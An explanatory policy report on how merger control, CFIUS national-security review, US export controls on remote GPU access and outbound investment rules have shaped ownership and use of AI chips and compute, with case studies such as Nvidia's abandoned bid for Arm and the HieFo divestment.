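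Both findings can be true. Investors may like an active market for start-ups and still avoid any field that a giant company has just entered. How much they lose when a dominant buyer is blocked then depends on whether somebody else will pay nearly as much. Two abandoned deals from outside the chip industry had very different outcomes. Adobe gave up its $20 billion bid for the design software company Figma in 2023 because of British and EU objections, and Figma listed in 2025 at roughly the same valuation. Amazon dropped its purchase of the robot vacuum maker iRobot in 2024 when the European Commission was preparing to object. iRobot went bankrupt the next year and its Chinese manufacturer took it over, which is close to the worst outcome for anyone concerned about rival states.

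### A check that happens once

The objection to the instrument is that reviewers get involved only when there is a deal, and companies can gain control of compute without one. Nvidia, for example, developed CUDA itself and released it in 2007. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power built it up mostly by ordering chips and building data centres, and merger authorities don't review chip orders.

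Even when there is a deal, the review is about who will own the company, not what its customers will do with the chips. If an authority clears the purchase of a cloud provider in March, the new owner could start renting chips in April to a foreign military laboratory, or to a developer that does no safety testing. The reviewers would have no further say unless their approval came with conditions on such rentals.

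People who make this objection favour several alternatives. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) proposes safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting duties for their developers, and possibly a licence requirement. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) would make cloud companies check the identity of their largest customers and report risky ones to the government, much as banks do. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) draws on the law of railways and utilities to propose standing rules for dominant companies, including duties to serve all customers on equal terms and limits on owning businesses at several layers of the supply chain.

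Supporters of export controls want to act on the chips themselves. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes the view of Anthropic and many China hawks in Washington that the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute, as AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic also wants to limit the speed of frontier development, and on this view America can safely slow down only if controls slow China as well. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others reply that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute.

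### The Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a large gap in American export controls let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters had needed a licence since 2023 to sell these chips to a company headquartered in China, even for use in another country. But BIS had also concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not get a licence to put Nvidia chips in its own data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent the same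 chips from a Malaysian company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" around the controls.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises its main provision in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

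"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For a single chip, that measure is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. A cluster of 20,000 H100s has about 26 times the threshold amount. The rule adds together data centres that work as a unified whole, so operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's computing across several sites.

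The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre operator bought its chips for permitted customers and later wants to provide more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers, that change can require a licence. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Merger control has no similar requirement for a company that changes its customers.

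A second provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports exemptions for companies with American headquarters, if monthly reports are filed, and for recommendation systems used by online shops and social media. The rule also formally abolishes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

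This rule comes closer than deal review to governing how compute is used, but it still mostly governs who the user is. Suppliers and data centres must investigate their customers, including any "direct or indirect ownership or control" from the restricted countries, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). CFIUS asks much the same thing about investors. The rule sets no safety conditions on what a customer from an unrestricted country can train.

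Its legal basis may also need strengthening. The licence requirement applies when chips are moved or their use changes, and does not cover every rental of computing power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access directly, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says that a perceived gap in BIS's powers helped the bill pass.

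Rhodium Group estimates that strict controls would double the American lead in compute in 2027, from 6 times the amount available to Chinese firms to 12 times. This would require the government to enforce limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. By 2030, the lead under these controls would be 17 times if China's chip production grew slowly, but only 5 times if it grew fast. Under a more permissive policy, it would be 5 times with slow growth and 3 times with fast growth. The controls therefore matter most if China struggles to make its own chips. The estimates do not isolate the effect of the November rule.

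### The French case against Nvidia

Competition authorities can bring a case for abuse of dominance even when there is no deal to review. Dominance itself is legal, though, so they have to prove that the company abused its position.

France's Autorité de la concurrence has taken this approach to Nvidia. Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, traces the case to September 2023, when investigators raided the company's French offices in an inquiry into cloud computing that led to a separate case against Nvidia. In a 2024 study of generative AI, the authority warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA. Merger control could not have addressed that dependence, since Nvidia did not buy CUDA from anyone.

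On 9 July 2026, the authority's general rapporteur, Umberto Berkani, said the investigation was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling. The general rapporteur runs investigations, and a separate board decides cases. If the board found an abuse, it could order Nvidia to change its conduct and fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Nvidia could appeal. The authority remains interested in the subject, and Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a meeting on it in December.

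Like the Intel case, this one has been slow. Nearly three years passed between the raid and Berkani's statement, and Nvidia's customers wrote much more CUDA code in that time. But an abuse case can address conduct that merger reviewers would not notice. For example, Nvidia helps smaller cloud companies finance purchases of its chips, and LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that this could expose it to an antitrust suit.

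### Where the four positions part

Supporters of dispersal and of national security screening think that stopping a deal changes who controls compute for years. Those who prefer other instruments suspect that a determined buyer will build what it wanted to buy or get it by contract. Researchers could test this by following deals that authorities stopped. If the target is still an independent supplier five years later and the buyer still lacks what it wanted, the review worked. If the target has failed, that supports the critics who worry about start-ups.

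**Coverage.** Deal review can't do much if compute rarely changes hands through deals that the law covers. Testing this argument would require measuring how much of the largest owners' growth came from acquisitions, and how much from chip orders, leases, minority stakes and hiring. Authorities are still testing what the law covers. American justice officials are asking whether Nvidia's recruitment of executives from the chip start-up Groq was a disguised purchase, according to LeMagIT's *Antitrust : le rapprochement entre Groq et Nvidia remis en question* (2026).

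Export controls are not obviously more independent of politics than deal review. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, and the Treasury also chairs CFIUS. The rule came out on the day President Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one Singapore company to avoid a quarrel with China. Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that China threatened countermeasures. China then waited to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). If similar deals got different decisions depending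 on the state of trade talks, that would be strong evidence that politics influences deal review.

Supporters of dispersing computing power expect that having more developers would mean less abuse of power. Evidence that dominant developers resist supervision more successfully would support their view. Supporters of concentration expect better supervision and more spending on safety, and evidence that developers cut back on testing when a rival catches up would support theirs. Whichever side is right, a reviewer might attach safety duties to the approval of a deal. Showing that this can work would require a legal basis for such duties and a case in which an authority imposed one and enforced it.

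## What antitrust reviews have done to chip mergers in the United States, Britain and the EU

Nvidia's failed attempt to buy Arm is the best evidence that merger control can change who owns AI hardware. Arm, a British company, designs central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software and, in AI data centres, pass work to the GPUs. In 2020 it licensed its designs to companies that sold chips, including Nvidia and many of Nvidia's rivals, and sold none of its own.

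On 13 September 2020, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for $40 billion, including about $12 billion in cash and $21.5 billion in Nvidia shares. Within 15 months, authorities in the United States and Europe had objected.

The CMA finished its first-phase report in July 2021. It had jurisdiction because British law then set a turnover threshold of only £1 million for companies that owned processor designs. The CMA's *NVIDIA* (2021) found a realistic prospect of harm to competition in data-centre CPUs, data-centre GPUs and network cards, and in chips for cars, games consoles and advanced connected devices.

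The companies notified the European Commission in September and offered commitments in October. The Commission thought the commitments so inadequate that it did not ask other companies about them. The European Commission's *Mergers* (2021) announced an in-depth inquiry on 27 October. The inquiry covered much the same products as the CMA's report, plus chips for personal computers. In November a British minister ordered a second-phase inquiry.

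On 2 December the FTC voted 4–0 to sue. Its complaint was narrower and covered driver-assistance chips, network cards and the Arm-based CPUs that cloud companies use. The trial was due to start in August 2022, but NVIDIA and SoftBank (2022) announced on 8 February that they were ending the deal because of "significant regulatory challenges". SoftBank kept $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance, and Nvidia kept a 20-year licence to Arm's technology. No authority had reached a final decision, so no judge ruled on the case against the merger.

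### How Nvidia could have used Arm against its rivals

That case was mainly about foreclosure, and its first premise was that Arm's designs are hard to replace. Each CPU runs a particular set of basic instructions, and software written for one set needs work before it will run on another. Most servers used the x86 set, which Intel and AMD control and did not license to others. A company such as Amazon that wanted to design its own server CPU therefore usually went to Arm, which had 70 to 80 per cent of the market for licensed CPU designs by value. Arm's position was even stronger in SmartNICs, which are network cards with processors that take over some of the work of a server's CPU. Nearly all SmartNICs, including Intel's, used Arm designs.

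An owner that wanted to hurt these licensees could keep new designs for itself or refuse to renew a licence. Less visibly, it could raise fees, give worse technical support or let its own engineers see a new design months before anyone else. Nvidia and Arm replied that long-term contracts protected the licensees. The CMA thought this protection was limited, because even a perpetual licence might not cover designs that Arm had yet to create, and a contract can't fully specify the quality of future research or support.

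Licensees also told Arm about their unreleased products so that its engineers could help with design and testing. According to the FTC, they did so because Arm was neutral, the "Switzerland" of the industry. If Nvidia had owned Arm, it could have used the information to launch similar products first, or licensees might have stopped sharing it and received less help.

The authorities also had to show that Nvidia would gain from doing this. An independent Arm earns more when more companies use its designs. Nvidia made its money from selling chips, and its annual turnover was about £12.9 billion against Arm's £1.5 billion. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival pays Arm $100 for each server CPU it sells, and that Nvidia would make $1,000 on a CPU of its own. Once Nvidia owned Arm, each sale the rival lost would cost Nvidia $100 in royalties, so Nvidia would break even if one in ten of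 those lost sales went to its own CPU.

Nvidia and Arm argued that few customers would move to Nvidia, since x86 chips had more than 90 per cent of the server CPU market and most customers would go to Intel or AMD instead. This argument was reasonable for CPUs but much weaker for SmartNICs, where all of Nvidia's major competitors relied on Arm.

The CMA's second theory was that Nvidia, which had more than 90 per cent of the data-centre GPU market, could make its GPUs work better with its own CPUs and network cards than with anyone else's, so that customers would buy all three from Nvidia.

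### The companies' defence

In their *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021), Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm told the FTC that it had Nvidia's incentives backwards. They argued that data centres need CPUs as well as GPUs, so better and cheaper CPUs should help Nvidia sell more GPUs, and Nvidia would therefore want as many companies as possible to use Arm's designs. They also said that Arm could not break into data centres alone, because Intel and AMD had far larger research budgets. Qualcomm had given up on server CPUs in 2018, and Broadcom and Marvell had also retreated.

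The argument about incentives has some force, but Nvidia was already developing a server CPU, Grace, that would compete with those of Arm's other licensees. The CMA gave little weight to Nvidia's statements that it would keep licensing openly, because Nvidia had made them either after announcing the deal or to its own board when it probably expected a review. The CMA also doubted that Arm's prospects were as poor as the companies said, given that Nvidia valued it at $40 billion.

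By December 2021, Nvidia's proposed remedies included a separate company to license Arm's designs outside China, barriers to stop licensees' secrets reaching Nvidia, and access for licensees at substantially the same time as Nvidia's own engineers. An earlier offer to the CMA would have lasted five years, with an independent trustee to monitor it. The CMA rejected that offer because the promises were hard to define, easy to get around and difficult to enforce. For example, a trustee would have had to work out whether a design was late because of an engineering problem or because a rival was waiting for it.

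### The British security inquiry

Britain also examined the deal on national security grounds. The NSIA was not yet in force, so the minister intervened in April 2021 under the older Enterprise Act. The CMA passed on the views of six outside parties but gave no security advice of its own. Some feared that American ownership would put Arm under American export rules, letting the US government decide where British technology could go. One thought a single owner of leading CPU and GPU technology would be an obvious target for attack. Another worried that foreign regulators might impose remedies giving their own governments some control over Arm.

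The UK government's *Proposed acquisition of ARM Limited by NVIDIA Corporation* (2021) sent the deal to a second-phase inquiry on both competition and security grounds. Nvidia withdrew before the inquiry finished, so nobody knows whether the security concerns would have been enough to stop the deal.

### Arm without Nvidia

SoftBank listed Arm on Nasdaq in September 2023 at a value of about $54 billion and kept about 90 per cent of it. The prediction that Arm would struggle alone now looks wrong. Arm says its designs' share of servers at the largest cloud companies rose from 15 per cent in 2024 to more than 50 per cent in 2025, and it expects more than 60 per cent by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026). The main Arm-based products are Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion, Microsoft's Cobalt and Nvidia's own systems.

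Arm's revenue in the three months to September 2026 was $1.44 billion, about three-quarters of its revenue for the whole 2020 financial year. Most of the latest growth came from new licences rather than royalties on each chip (Hsiao, 2026, *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*), but royalties from data centres doubled in a year.

Arm's growth without Nvidia is good evidence against the companies' claim that Arm needed Nvidia's money, but much weaker evidence for the authorities' claim that Nvidia would have harmed its rivals. An Nvidia-owned Arm might have kept licensing to everyone and grown just as fast, since the AI boom raised demand for almost everything in a data centre. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have committed less to Arm if each new chip had depended on a competitor's goodwill. Nvidia still built and sold Arm-based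 CPUs under its licence, which suggests that some of the promised benefits did not require a merger.

Arm has also become less neutral even though Nvidia did not buy it. In March 2026 it launched its own data-centre CPU, the AGI CPU. *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028* (Wang, 2026) describes Arm's expansion from licensing designs to selling finished chips. Arm expects the first commercial deliveries in early 2027 and up to $2 billion of revenue from the chip by March 2028. It now has a reason to favour its own chip over those of its licensees, which is much the same conflict of interest that the authorities feared in 2021.

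Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Qualcomm, an Arm licensee, had already complained to American, EU and South Korean authorities that Arm was restricting access to its technology, which Arm denied. Merger control did not apply to Arm's new chip because Arm designed it instead of buying a company that made one. An authority that wanted to act would need to bring an abuse of dominance case or its American equivalent.

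### SoftBank buys Ampere

SoftBank did, however, buy a maker of Arm-based server CPUs. In March 2025, it announced that it would pay $6.5 billion in cash for Ampere, an American company whose lead investors were the private equity firm Carlyle and the software and cloud company Oracle. In November, the FTC granted early termination of its review, so the companies no longer had to wait to complete the deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *SoftBank’s $6.5 Billion Deal for Chip Firm Ampere Wins FTC Nod* (2025). The sale closed that month.

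When Arm's main owner bought Ampere in 2025, it gained an interest in the success of one Arm licensee over the others. The deal resembles Nvidia's bid for Arm in that respect. In 2021, the CMA had named Ampere as one of the data-centre companies that depended on Arm's designs.

The FTC does not publish reasons when it ends a review early, but it may have been less worried because SoftBank had a weaker incentive to foreclose rivals than Nvidia did. Nvidia's chip sales were many times larger than Arm's licensing revenue, so it could afford to lose some royalties. Ampere was much smaller than Arm, so SoftBank would have put the larger business at risk if it had mistreated Amazon or Google to help Ampere. Arm's plans for its own chip make this reasoning weaker than it was in 2025.

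### Fourteen deals

The table covers fourteen large deals, announced from 2015 to 2025, in which companies already in the chip industry bought makers of chips, chip designs, chipmaking tools or related data-centre technology. It leaves out other large deals that went through without conditions, such as Analog Devices' purchases of Linear and Maxim, so authorities intervened less often in the industry as a whole than in this group. "Cleared" includes American deals in which the waiting period ended without a challenge. A dash means the authority announced no review. Until 2021, a review by the Commission normally replaced a British one.

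| Deal and year announced | Price | United States | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXP–Freescale, 2015 | $12bn | Conditions | Conditions | Left to EU |
| Avago–Broadcom, 2015 | $37bn | Cleared | Cleared | Left to EU |
| Intel–Altera, 2015 | $17bn | Cleared | Cleared | Left to EU |
| Western Digital–SanDisk, 2015 | $19bn | Cleared | Cleared | Left to EU |
| Lam Research–KLA-Tencor, 2015 | $11bn | Abandoned after objections | – | – |
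| Qualcomm–NXP, 2016 | $44bn after a raised offer | Cleared | Conditions | Left to EU |
| Broadcom–Brocade, 2016 | $6bn | Conditions | Conditions | Left to EU |
| Nvidia–Mellanox, 2019 | $7bn | Cleared | Cleared | Left to EU |
| Nvidia–Arm, 2020 | $40bn | Abandoned during lawsuit | Abandoned in second phase | Abandoned in second phase |
| SK hynix–Intel's flash memory business, 2020 | $9bn | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
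| AMD–Xilinx, 2020 | $35bn | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Broadcom–VMware, 2022 | $61bn | Cleared | Conditions | Cleared in second phase |
| Synopsys–Ansys, 2024 | $35bn | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions |
| SoftBank–Ampere, 2025 | $6.5bn | Cleared | – | – |

No Western competition authority formally blocked any of the fourteen deals. The parties abandoned two after authorities objected. Five received conditions from at least one authority, and seven went through without any. One of the five, Qualcomm's planned purchase of NXP, later collapsed because China had not approved it. The table leaves out Broadcom's 2017 bid for Qualcomm, which President Trump blocked on security grounds.

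The objection to the other abandoned deal, between Lam and KLA, was similar to the one about Arm. Lam makes machines that etch and coat silicon wafers, and KLA makes the equipment that chipmakers use to inspect the results. Lam's competitors needed KLA's equipment to develop their own machines, and the Justice Department was concerned that a merged company could hold them back by delaying their access to it. The companies called off the merger in October 2016. KLA is still independent ten years later, so the review had a lasting effect on ownership.

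A deal dropped during antitrust review can still go through later. In March 2024, Qualcomm dropped its purchase of Autotalks, a small Israeli maker of chips that let cars communicate with each other, while American, British and EU authorities were reviewing the deal. Qualcomm bought the company in June 2025.

### What the conditions did

Before their merger, NXP and Freescale were two of the main makers of radio-frequency power chips, which amplify signals in mobile phone masts. American and EU authorities required NXP to sell its business in these chips to preserve competition. JAC Capital, a Chinese state-backed investment company, bought it for $1.8 billion. The sale preserved a competitor, as supporters of dispersal would want, but did so by transferring chip technology to a Chinese owner, which supporters of national security screening would probably have opposed.

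Broadcom twice won the European Commission's approval for acquisitions by making promises about its conduct. In buying Brocade, it promised that Brocade's storage network switches would keep working properly with a rival's adapter cards. When Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one server do the work of several, it made similar promises to protect Marvell, its only competitor in those cards.

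The authorities accepted these promises but not the similar ones Nvidia made about Arm. Broadcom's were easier to monitor because they concerned one type of card and one obvious rival, which would quickly notice if something stopped working and had good reason to complain. Nvidia would have had to treat hundreds of Arm licensees in several industries fairly over designs that did not exist yet.

### Evidence from economic models

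Few studies compare chip markets before and after a merger, but economists have modelled related questions. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, used data on personal computer processors to simulate a market in which Intel had no competitor. In their simulation, processors improved 4.2 per cent faster without AMD, partly because a monopolist has to give people who already own its chips a reason to buy new ones. However, higher prices left consumers $12 billion a year worse off. If the same held for AI chips, a monopoly would speed up progress slightly but make compute more expensive for buyers, so both supporters and opponents of a merger could cite the result.

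Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, studied hard disk drives, where the number of manufacturers fell from about a dozen to three over 20 years. They simulated different rules for when authorities should block further mergers and found that the usual rule of thumb, stepping in when three or fewer firms are left, struck about the right balance between keeping prices down and letting firms benefit from mergers. High-bandwidth memory has three large suppliers, so that rule would block any merger between them. The rule does not help in judging a deal like Nvidia's attempted purchase of Arm, which would have left the number of competitors unchanged.

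### Growth without mergers

The OECD describes competition enforcement in AI infrastructure as limited so far. One reason is that Nvidia, the most important company in the industry, grew mostly by selling its own products. It already led in data-centre GPUs when it bid for Arm, thanks largely to its own chips and CUDA software. Its annual revenue then rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025. Its largest acquisition in those two years was Run:ai, whose software shares out work among GPUs, for about $700 million.

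Even the strictest merger policy would not have prevented most of this growth. If the authorities had also stopped Nvidia from buying Mellanox in 2019, Nvidia would have lacked its own InfiniBand networking and might have had to buy it from Mellanox on the same terms as AMD. That would have mattered in large AI clusters, but Nvidia would still have had its GPUs and CUDA, and developers would still have wanted them.

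## What CFIUS has done in chips and AI

While Western competition authorities formally blocked none of the fourteen deals, American presidents have blocked or unwound four chip acquisitions since 2016 after CFIUS reviewed them, and a fifth collapsed when CFIUS would not approve it. Four of the five buyers had Chinese owners or backers. The other, Broadcom, was legally Singaporean at the time.

### The caseload in 2025

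In its annual report, published in August 2026, CFIUS counted 347 transactions for 2025, of which 207 were full notices and 140 were short declarations. It opened an investigation into 114 of the notices. Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them, in most cases because CFIUS had told them the deal posed a security risk and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS found no adequate conditions or the companies rejected those it proposed. Two notices led to presidential orders.

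Companies that make chips and other electronic components were the targets in 17 CFIUS notices, up from 4 in 2024. Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) calls this a resurgence, though there were 16 in 2023. The 17 notices include refilings, so a deal withdrawn and refiled twice would count three times. CFIUS does not publish the number of distinct chip deals.

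Data-centre and web-hosting businesses were the targets in six notices, up from one in 2023. AI developers have no category of their own and could appear under software, research or computer services, so the published figures don't show how many of them CFIUS reviewed.

CFIUS also searches for deals that nobody filed, using tips, news reports, commercial databases and classified intelligence. In 2025, it identified thousands of possible cases and looked into 90 of them. It opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for filings in nine. The last three numbers were slightly lower than in 2024, and Latham & Watkins thinks this was partly because of government shutdowns.

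### Deals that the counts miss

Between 2016 and 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices with CFIUS, and presidents made decisions on nine of them, or 0.4 per cent. Companies withdrew 555, about a quarter. Because filings are confidential, outsiders often never learn of a withdrawn deal. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made a Saudi Aramco fund sell its shares in Rain, an American AI chip start-up, but CFIUS made no announcement.

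Some companies turn down foreign buyers before CFIUS has a deal to review. In 2015, China's state-backed Tsinghua Unigroup proposed buying Micron for $23 billion. Micron reportedly thought the American government would never allow it, and the talks ended without a deal. Micron now supplies high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, so the failed bid may have mattered more than any deal CFIUS formally reviewed.

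In early 2016, the American chipmaker Fairchild rejected an offer of $21.70 a share from two Chinese investors and kept its agreement to sell to an American rival, ON Semiconductor, for $20. Fairchild said the risk that CFIUS would refuse was too high. Suppose that its shares would have fallen to $15 after a failed sale, and that ON's offer was certain to go through. The Chinese offer would then have been better for shareholders only if its chance of approval, p, satisfied:

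21.70p + 15(1 − p) > 20

So p had to be above about 75 per cent. CFIUS can therefore change who buys a company even when it would probably have approved the foreign bid.

Buyers from allied countries can also fail to win CFIUS approval. Germany's Infineon agreed in 2016 to pay $850 million for Wolfspeed, which made silicon carbide and gallium nitride chips, but gave up in 2017 because it could not satisfy CFIUS. Wolfspeed's American parent kept the business, later took its name, borrowed heavily to expand, and filed for bankruptcy in 2025. The company's own decisions contributed a lot to the bankruptcy, but the review had prevented the sale of the business to a strong owner.

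Deterrence is hard to measure because there is no record of the offers that investors decided not to make. Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2025, more than investors from any other country, but accounted for only eight of the cases involving American critical technology companies. Japanese investors accounted for 20 of those cases. Latham & Watkins suggests that Chinese investors may be choosing their targets more carefully, which would be consistent with deterrence. They may also be less interested in these companies than they were ten years ago.

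### From Aixtron to Magnachip

Aixtron is a German company whose machines grow thin crystal layers for chips made from materials such as gallium nitride. In 2016, a Chinese investment fund, Fujian Grand Chip, offered about €670 million for it. The Treasury said Aixtron's technical knowledge had military applications and that its American business contributed to that knowledge. President Obama blocked the purchase of the American business, the only part of the deal he had the power to prohibit. The offer depended on American approval, so the whole deal collapsed that December.

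In September 2017, President Trump blocked the $1.3 billion sale of Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon company that makes programmable chips. The buyer, Canyon Bridge, was a California private equity firm with money from the Chinese state. The White House gave four reasons: the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role in the deal, the importance of a secure chip supply chain, and the U.S. government's use of Lattice's products. Lattice stayed independent, and its shares later traded at several times the $8.30 Canyon Bridge offered. That month, Canyon Bridge also agreed to buy Imagination, a British designer of graphics processors. Imagination arranged to sell its American processor business separately, which kept CFIUS out of that deal.

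Broadcom's hostile bid for Qualcomm was much larger, at about $117 billion. In a March 2018 letter, the Treasury expressed the unusual concern that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending to raise short-term profits, and that China's Huawei would then take the lead in 5G mobile networks. It did not accuse Broadcom of planning to send technology to China. Before the companies had reached any agreement, CFIUS ordered Qualcomm to postpone a shareholder vote on Broadcom's candidates for its board. Trump blocked the bid a week later.

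Broadcom was already moving its legal home to the United States and completed the move that April. As an American company, it was no longer subject to CFIUS review when it bought the software companies CA Technologies and VMware, though its management and its practice of cutting costs after acquisitions had not changed.

CFIUS can intervene in the sale of a company with only a small connection to the United States, as it did with Magnachip. Magnachip made display and power chips, and nearly all its staff and factories were in South Korea, but it was incorporated in Delaware and listed in New York. The Chinese private equity firm Wise Road agreed in March 2021 to buy it for $1.4 billion, and the companies did not file with CFIUS. CFIUS asked them to file, ordered them not to close the deal during the review, and told them in August that the sale posed a national security risk. It published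 no detailed reasons. The companies abandoned the deal in December, without any presidential decision. Magnachip stayed independent, but by 2025 its shares were worth less than a fifth of the $29 Wise Road had offered.

### HieFo and Emcore's chip business

The latest case is by far the smallest. Emcore, a New Jersey company that makes navigation equipment, also owned a factory in Alhambra, California, that made indium phosphide chips. These chips produce laser light for fibre-optic cables, including those that carry data within and between AI data centres. HieFo bought the business for $2.92 million (*Washington Examiner*, *Trump blocks HieFo from acquiring Emcore chip assets over national security concerns*, 2026).

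Genzao Zhang, Emcore's former vice president of engineering, founded the American company HieFo to buy the business. But the presidential order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, found that a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo. HieFo bought the business on 30 April 2024, according to the order. It had not told CFIUS and filed only after the committee's team for non-notified deals investigated.

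CFIUS identified a risk that the buyer could gain access to Emcore's "intellectual property, proprietary know-how, and expertise", and a risk that it could divert the supply of chips away from the United States (Treasury, quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026).

On 2 January 2026, 20 months after the purchase, Trump gave HieFo 180 days to sell everything it had acquired. Arnold & Porter's *Executive Order Requires Chinese-Controlled Firm's Divestment of EMCORE Corporation's Digital Chips Business* (2026) sets out the terms. HieFo had a week to block outsiders' access to the technology, had to report to CFIUS every week until the sale, and could not keep copies of the intellectual property afterwards. Government staff could inspect its buildings and computer systems and interview its employees. CFIUS could also reject any proposed buyer, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *President Trump Issues Order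 Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026).

The American chip company Semtech bought HieFo for about $34 million in cash, and CFIUS did not object, according to Semiconductor Today's *Semtech expands data-center portfolio by acquiring HieFo for $34m* (2026). The sale took about two months. Semtech plans to hire more people and expand production in Alhambra.

This succeeded against the risk of diversion, since the factory now has an American owner that wants to supply American data centres. The order's effect on know-how is less clear, because HieFo had already run the business for 20 months. Zhang had also worked on the technology at Emcore, so at least some of that knowledge would have been outside CFIUS's control even if it had blocked the purchase at the start.

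The sale price was nearly twelve times what HieFo had paid. Demand for optical chips had risen in the meantime and HieFo had developed the business, so the order may have cost HieFo's owners little. A forced sale in a weak market could be much more damaging.

### American money going abroad

Since January 2025, a separate Treasury programme has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. The concern is more about the advice, contacts and reputation that American investors often bring than about their money.

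Unlike a CFIUS review, this outbound screening has no committee that judges each deal. Investors must determine for themselves whether the rules prohibit an investment, require them to report it to the Treasury, or do neither. The Treasury received about 100 reports in the first 21 months, according to its proposed rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

The rules now in force partly classify AI companies by the number of computing operations used to train their models. They prohibit investment in a company developing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Above 10²³, the investor must report the deal. The rules also prohibit investment in models of any size for some military, intelligence and surveillance uses. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, about 2,900 Nvidia H100 chips would reach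 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, and 29 would reach 10²³.

A standard estimate of training compute, C, multiplies the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, N, by the number of pieces it trains on, D, and then by six:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion parameters for each token. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the prohibition threshold. Although it was one of the best Chinese models of its time, its compute alone would not have triggered the prohibition.

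Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered, and extended the rules beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. According to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the longer list of countries will probably change little, because sanctions and other rules already restrict investment there.

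On 22 October 2026, the Treasury proposed dropping the compute thresholds. Under the proposal, Americans could not invest in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. Rhodium Group says in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) that the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots and drones. It attributes the change to a recognition that AI is advancing too fast for any one benchmark to identify the advanced models.

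A flat ban is easier to apply than a threshold, but it treats a company making warehouse robots like one training a frontier model, so it is a poor way to single out the most dangerous systems.

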